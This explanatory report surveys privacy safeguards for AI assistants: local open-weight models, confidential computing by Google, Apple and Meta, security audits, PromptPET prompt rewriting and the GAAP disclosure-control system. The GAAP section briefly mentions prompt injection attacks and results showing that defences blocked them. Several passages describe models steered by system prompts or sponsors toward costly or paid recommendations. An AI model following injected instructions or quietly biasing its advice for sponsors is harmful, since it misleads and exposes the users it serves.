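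A user can avoid the operator by running an *open-weight* model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download. The company sol pbc makes a journal app whose small model organises a person's notes on her own machine. According to *confidential processing* (jer and extro, 2026), most mainstream computers can run the model, and the company offers it in the cloud to people with older ones. But running errands is much harder than organising notes. Google's mid-sized Gemma 3 model, with 12 billion parameters, takes up about 9 GB of graphics memory even after compression, and the largest open-weight models are far too big for a home computer. If Nora rented a server to run one of those, she would have to trust the company that owned it.

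Perplexity combines the two approaches. Since September 2026, its agent has been able to start a task with cloud models and hand the confidential parts to an open-weight model on the user's Mac (Nuñez (2026), in *Your files stay put*). How much this protects the user depends on what the local model passes back. If it reads Nora's bank statements and reports only that she can afford $1,900 a month in rent, the cloud model still receives valuable information about her, though none of her transactions.

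If Nora ran her own model, she would write the system prompt herself, a protection that no other safeguard in the table offers. The open models in the flight experiments recommended expensive flights largely because a system prompt encouraged it. Her model could still favor certain brands because of its training, or pass on a paid listing from a connected tool.

### How confidential computing works

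Confidential computing tries to give a cloud server the privacy of a personal device. Google's version, Private AI Compute, runs Gemini models for features on Pixel phones. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes the process, which in simplified form has five steps:

1. Nora's phone hides who is asking. One server checks that the phone is genuine and gives it an anonymous token. A relay run by another company then hides the phone's internet address.
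2. The server proves what software it is running. Its hardware records a hash of the software as it starts and signs the record with a key that the software can't forge. This signed proof is called an *attestation*.
3. The phone checks the proof. If the proof is not valid, the phone sends nothing.
4. The phone encrypts the request so that only the server it has checked can read it. Google's network and staff see only scrambled data.
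5. The server decrypts the request in isolated memory, answers it, and discards it at the end of the session.

The third step depends on who decides what counts as valid. When Google launched Private AI Compute in November 2025, its internal systems checked each server and gave the approved ones a secret key, and phones connected only to servers that had the key. Google published hashes of its server software but postponed outside inspection of the attestations. *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that by September 2026 Google had published a tamper-proof record of the software and the results of an independent audit.

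Sol pbc gives itself less discretion over which servers its app accepts, because it can't change them without publishing a new release that anyone can examine. The app checks evidence from the server's processor, its graphics chip and the record of what the server started, and compares the results with values built into the open-source release that the user installed.

Meta uses a similar design to summarise WhatsApp messages, which it can't otherwise read. An outside company, Cloudflare, keeps the public log of approved software, and another, Fastly, relays the requests so that Meta doesn't learn who sent them (NCC Group, 2025).

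These services cover only some features. Google first used Private AI Compute for Magic Cue, which offers timely suggestions on Pixel 10 phones, and for summaries in the Recorder app (*Google's New AI Compute Platform Designed to Tackle Privacy Concerns*). The ordinary Gemini app must follow different rules, because Google stores its chats and human reviewers may read them.

An assistant that forgets every request is also a poor one. In September 2026 Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* announced a lasting memory for the system. Google will store each user's memory encrypted, with the keys only on her devices. When she makes a request, her device will connect to a protected server, which will decrypt the memory briefly, add anything new and encrypt it again. Google presents uses such as resuming a conversation on another device as possibilities,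 not current products.

### How Siri uses Google's models

The new Siri relies on models that Apple built with Gemini technology. Stan (2026), in *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC*, counts five new models and three levels of privacy protection. Requests too hard for the phone go to Private Cloud Compute, Apple's confidential service, which runs on Apple's own servers and on machines in Google's cloud.

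The plan seems to have changed. *White Label Gemini on Private Cloud Compute* quotes an earlier Bloomberg report that the Gemini-based model would run on Apple's servers and that Google would therefore have no access to Apple's data. Google now owns some of the machines, so keeping the data from Google depends on encryption and attestation.

Apple keeps a permanent record of every Google machine in the service, so nobody can secretly add another. Hardware from at least two independent manufacturers must verify the software for any parts that could leak data if someone tampered with them. Apple also publishes the software and promises to let researchers test live servers. If the system works as described, Google has supplied much of the technology for Siri's models without receiving Nora's questions. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) gives Google's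 account, which agrees with Apple's, but the two companies are describing a joint product.

For Apple's *SOC 3* (2026), the accounting firm Ernst & Young examined Apple's claims about its controls over the system that sets up Private Cloud Compute servers. The report covers the year to April 2026, before Apple announced the move to Google's cloud in June.

### Flaws that reviewers found

The security firm Trail of Bits spent 12 weeks auditing WhatsApp's system before its launch. Its report, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), lists 28 issues, eight of them high severity. One serious issue was that a phone couldn't be sure that a server's proof, called an attestation, was recent and not a replay of an old one. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the server software to confirm that it matched what Meta was running. Meta patched all the vulnerabilities that broke WhatsApp's privacy model,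 according to the firm's *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026). The firm concluded that protected hardware is no "silver bullet", because any input that the attestation doesn't cover can give attackers a way in.

In 2025, another security firm reviewed selected parts of Google's system and found that, under certain conditions, the timing of traffic through the relay could reveal who had sent a request (NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025)). Google considered the risk low because so many people use the relay at once that their traffic is hard to tell apart (The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025)). Trail of Bits audited the new memory system in September 2026.

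Smaller services can fall well short of their marketing. *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference* reports a check of an encrypted service offered through the AI company Venice. The attestation was real, but it didn't show whether someone had added a key that allowed remote login to the protected machine, and it didn't cover the model or the software that ran it. The check still gave more evidence than an ordinary privacy policy would.

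Reviewers found these problems because the companies invited them to look or published enough for them to examine. An ordinary chatbot has no comparable list of flaws because its operator can read everything by design.

### When the operator writes the approved software

Attestation proves which program a server runs, but not that the program is good for the user, because the operator writes the program and decides which versions its devices accept.

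Suppose an operator updates its server software to choose ads inside the protected memory and adds the new version's hash to the public log. Nora's phone checks the server, finds approved software and sends her question about packing a kitchen. The server returns an answer and an ad for a moving company, then erases the question. No employee or advertiser has seen the question, and the operator learns only that the ad ran 40,000 times that day. The operator has kept every privacy promise about access, but Nora has still received an ad based on her conversation. If the assistant had a lasting memory, the same software could choose ads based on years of her history.

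Google already has part of the technology for this. Private AI Compute can produce statistics that show Google only anonymous totals, which Google uses for analysis. Nothing suggests that Google or Apple plans to choose ads this way, but the design wouldn't prevent it.

Public logs make such a change easier to discover, but how much outsiders learn depends on what the operator publishes. A hash shows only that the software has changed. Someone with the program can work out what it does, and source code makes that much easier. Kerner reports that Cohere, a Canadian AI company, plans to open-source all the software that runs its confidential service so that auditors can check that it doesn't log or export customers' data.

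Publishing the code wouldn't reveal a bias in the model, because nobody can find a preference for a particular hotel by reading billions of parameters. Some of the instructions given to a model are easier to track. WhatsApp's public log includes hashes of the prompts that Meta uses, so outsiders could at least tell if Meta changed one.

### Rewriting the prompt before it leaves

Nora could also protect herself without the operator's cooperation by changing what she sends. *PromptPET* (Yang and Iqbal, 2026) describes a program on the user's computer that rewrites each prompt before it goes to the chatbot. The paper assumes that the operator answers honestly but builds an advertising profile from everything it reads.

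A local model, the same Gemma 3 mentioned above, finds each phrase that reveals something about the user and estimates how much the answer depends on it. It compares the phrases with a list of 656 traits and interests that advertisers use to classify people. PromptPET then handles each phrase in one of four ways. Suppose Nora asks for a physiotherapist in Denver:

| Treatment | What happens to "physiotherapist" | Privacy | Usefulness | Prompts scoring above 0.5 on both |
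|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Stays | 0.21 | 0.90 | 21.1% |
| Redact | Becomes a blank | 0.59 | 0.63 | 39.4% |
| Abstract | Becomes "health service" | 0.70 | 0.65 | 51.2% |
| Replace | Becomes "optician" | 0.62 | 0.67 | 41.9% |
| Noise | Stays, and PromptPET adds a separate request for a dentist | 0.77 | 0.76 | 73.7% |
| PromptPET's mixture | Depends on the phrase | 0.78 | 0.75 | 73.8% |

The scores come from 2,182 real chatbot prompts that contained sensitive information, with GPT-4.1 acting as both the chatbot and the profiler. The less the profile from the rewritten prompt resembles the profile from the original, the higher the privacy score. The usefulness score measures how much of the answer to the original prompt is kept in the answer to the rewritten one. Unchanged prompts score only 0.90 on usefulness because a chatbot rarely gives the same answer twice. Compared with that baseline,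 PromptPET lowers usefulness by about 0.15.

Adding noise does little harm to the answers because the real request stays intact. The chatbot answers the real and invented requests separately, and PromptPET deletes the answer about dentists before Nora sees it. This recovered the right answer 97.6% of the time. PromptPET learned rules for choosing among the four treatments and used noise for 84.8% of phrases. At full strength, this mixture is no better than noise alone, but it helps more at lighter settings, where generalising a phrase sometimes works better than adding noise.

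PromptPET failed to protect the user's profile in 17.5% of prompts, although it rewrote an average of about three phrases in each. The profiler could still work out the person's interests from the surrounding text because the local model had missed clues that GPT-4.1 picked up. This is also evidence of the gap between models that run at home and those in the cloud. In another 7.6% of prompts, the answer lost too much of its usefulness, often because PromptPET had deleted something the chatbot needed.

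A more serious weakness is that Yang and Iqbal tested only single prompts. If Nora asks ten questions about her move over a month, and PromptPET adds a different decoy to each, the operator sees the move ten times and each decoy about once. Yang and Iqbal leave comparisons across prompts for later work and argue that the law would deter an operator from deliberately defeating a privacy tool. But an ordinary ad system that gives more weight to frequent interests would filter out most of the decoys without anyone intending it. PromptPET also doesn't protect data in connected accounts, because an assistant that reads Nora's mailbox gets the original emails.

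### Asking before each disclosure

*An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes GAAP (Guaranteed Accounting for Agent Privacy), which controls what an assistant passes on while it runs errands. It is designed for a model that might make mistakes or be tricked, for example by a *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the assistant reads.

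Suppose Nora asks her assistant to apply for an apartment, and the application needs her salary, which she keeps in GAAP's private store under the name "salary". The model writes a plan that refers to the salary by name, without receiving the number. GAAP carries out the plan and labels the salary and anything derived from it. Before sending labelled data, GAAP checks whether Nora has allowed that item to go to that recipient. If she hasn't decided, GAAP prompts her and saves her answer.

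GAAP also logs past disclosures. If Nora later asks the assistant to forward the landlord's confirmation to her sister, GAAP checks whether her sister is allowed to see Nora's salary, because the log shows that the landlord has it and the confirmation might therefore include it.

Stanley and colleagues tried seven attacks on 20 tasks. All seven succeeded on at least some tasks against an unprotected assistant, and five succeeded against each of two other defences that relied on a language model's judgement. GAAP blocked all seven because fixed rules, which the model can't override, determine what data leaves. But the rules depend on correct descriptions of each outside tool. If a description left out a company that receives the data, GAAP wouldn't ask about it.

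| Measure | Unprotected assistant | GAAP |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 28 seconds | 188 seconds |
| Cost of the 157 tasks in two standard test sets | $28 | $81 |
| Tasks completed | Baseline | About the same on one standard set, about 10% lower on the other, and two fewer of the researchers' own 20 |
| Questions to the user per task | None | 1.5 |

Each task costs about 18 cents without GAAP and 51 cents with it. At ten tasks a day, GAAP would add roughly $100 a month. Much of the extra time and money goes to planning for situations that never arise.

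Nora would also have to answer about 15 questions a day, although the number should fall as GAAP learns her preferences. Without remembered answers, GAAP asked an average of 3.8 questions a task, and one task needed 57. The researchers mostly supplied the answers automatically, so the experiment doesn't show whether a tired person would read the fifteenth question or approve it without reading it. In the two standard test sets, they assumed that the user approved everything.

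GAAP does not protect what Nora types into the chat. She told the assistant about her resignation in a prompt, so GAAP has no label for it and wouldn't stop the assistant from mentioning it to her manager. Her recruiter's email is safer, because GAAP labels anything fetched from her mailbox.

GAAP treats the company behind the model as one more recipient, so the model can't read the recruiter's email unless Nora agrees. But she can only allow or refuse, so she can't let OpenAI read the email to answer her question while forbidding it to use the salary for ads. In the language of contextual integrity, GAAP controls who receives which information but not the conditions under which they receive it. If the operator runs GAAP on its own servers, GAAP still protects Nora from attackers but not from the operator.

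### Why sponsors can still influence answers

Each of these safeguards limits where Nora's data goes, but a sponsor doesn't need her data to influence an answer. The operator in the hotel example could recommend hotel B for its commission without knowing anything about Nora. A confidential server could run a model instructed to favour hotel B and still pass every check. PromptPET would hide her back pain, but the recommendation would still be biased. GAAP would request her permission to share her card details with hotel B, and she would agree because she wants to book a room. Stanley and colleagues state that GAAP protects only data confidentiality and doesn't prevent other bad behaviour.

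Sponsorship labels in the interface would help somewhat if the assistant's app, not the model, controlled them, as Pouryousef and colleagues proposed. Labels had no clear effect on choices in the book experiment, so they are more useful for showing sponsorship to regulators and journalists than for protecting individual shoppers.

Outside audits of recommendations could detect unlabeled bias, and confidential computing could make those audits more reliable. With anonymous requests, the server can't easily tell an auditor from Nora, and attestation can show that the auditor tested the same software that she uses. Google says one purpose of its design is to let people check that the audited software matches the live software.

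The match would have to include everything that affects the answer. Lists of sponsors and their payments change daily, so an operator would probably load them after the server starts, where the attestation doesn't cover them. An auditor would also need a signed record of that data. Otherwise the operator could show an unbiased program and give it a biased list.

If users paid for the assistant, its operator would have less motive to take hotel B's money, because it wouldn't need the money and would lose income when a customer left. But the operator could still collect commissions as well as subscriptions, so Nora would need a promise that it takes no payment from anyone whose products its assistant might recommend. The FTC could enforce that promise, but somebody would first have to find the payments, and a careful operator would leave no trace of them in the assistant's answers. Assistants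 for people who can't afford a subscription would need other funding, such as the surcharge on business users that Hitzig suggested.
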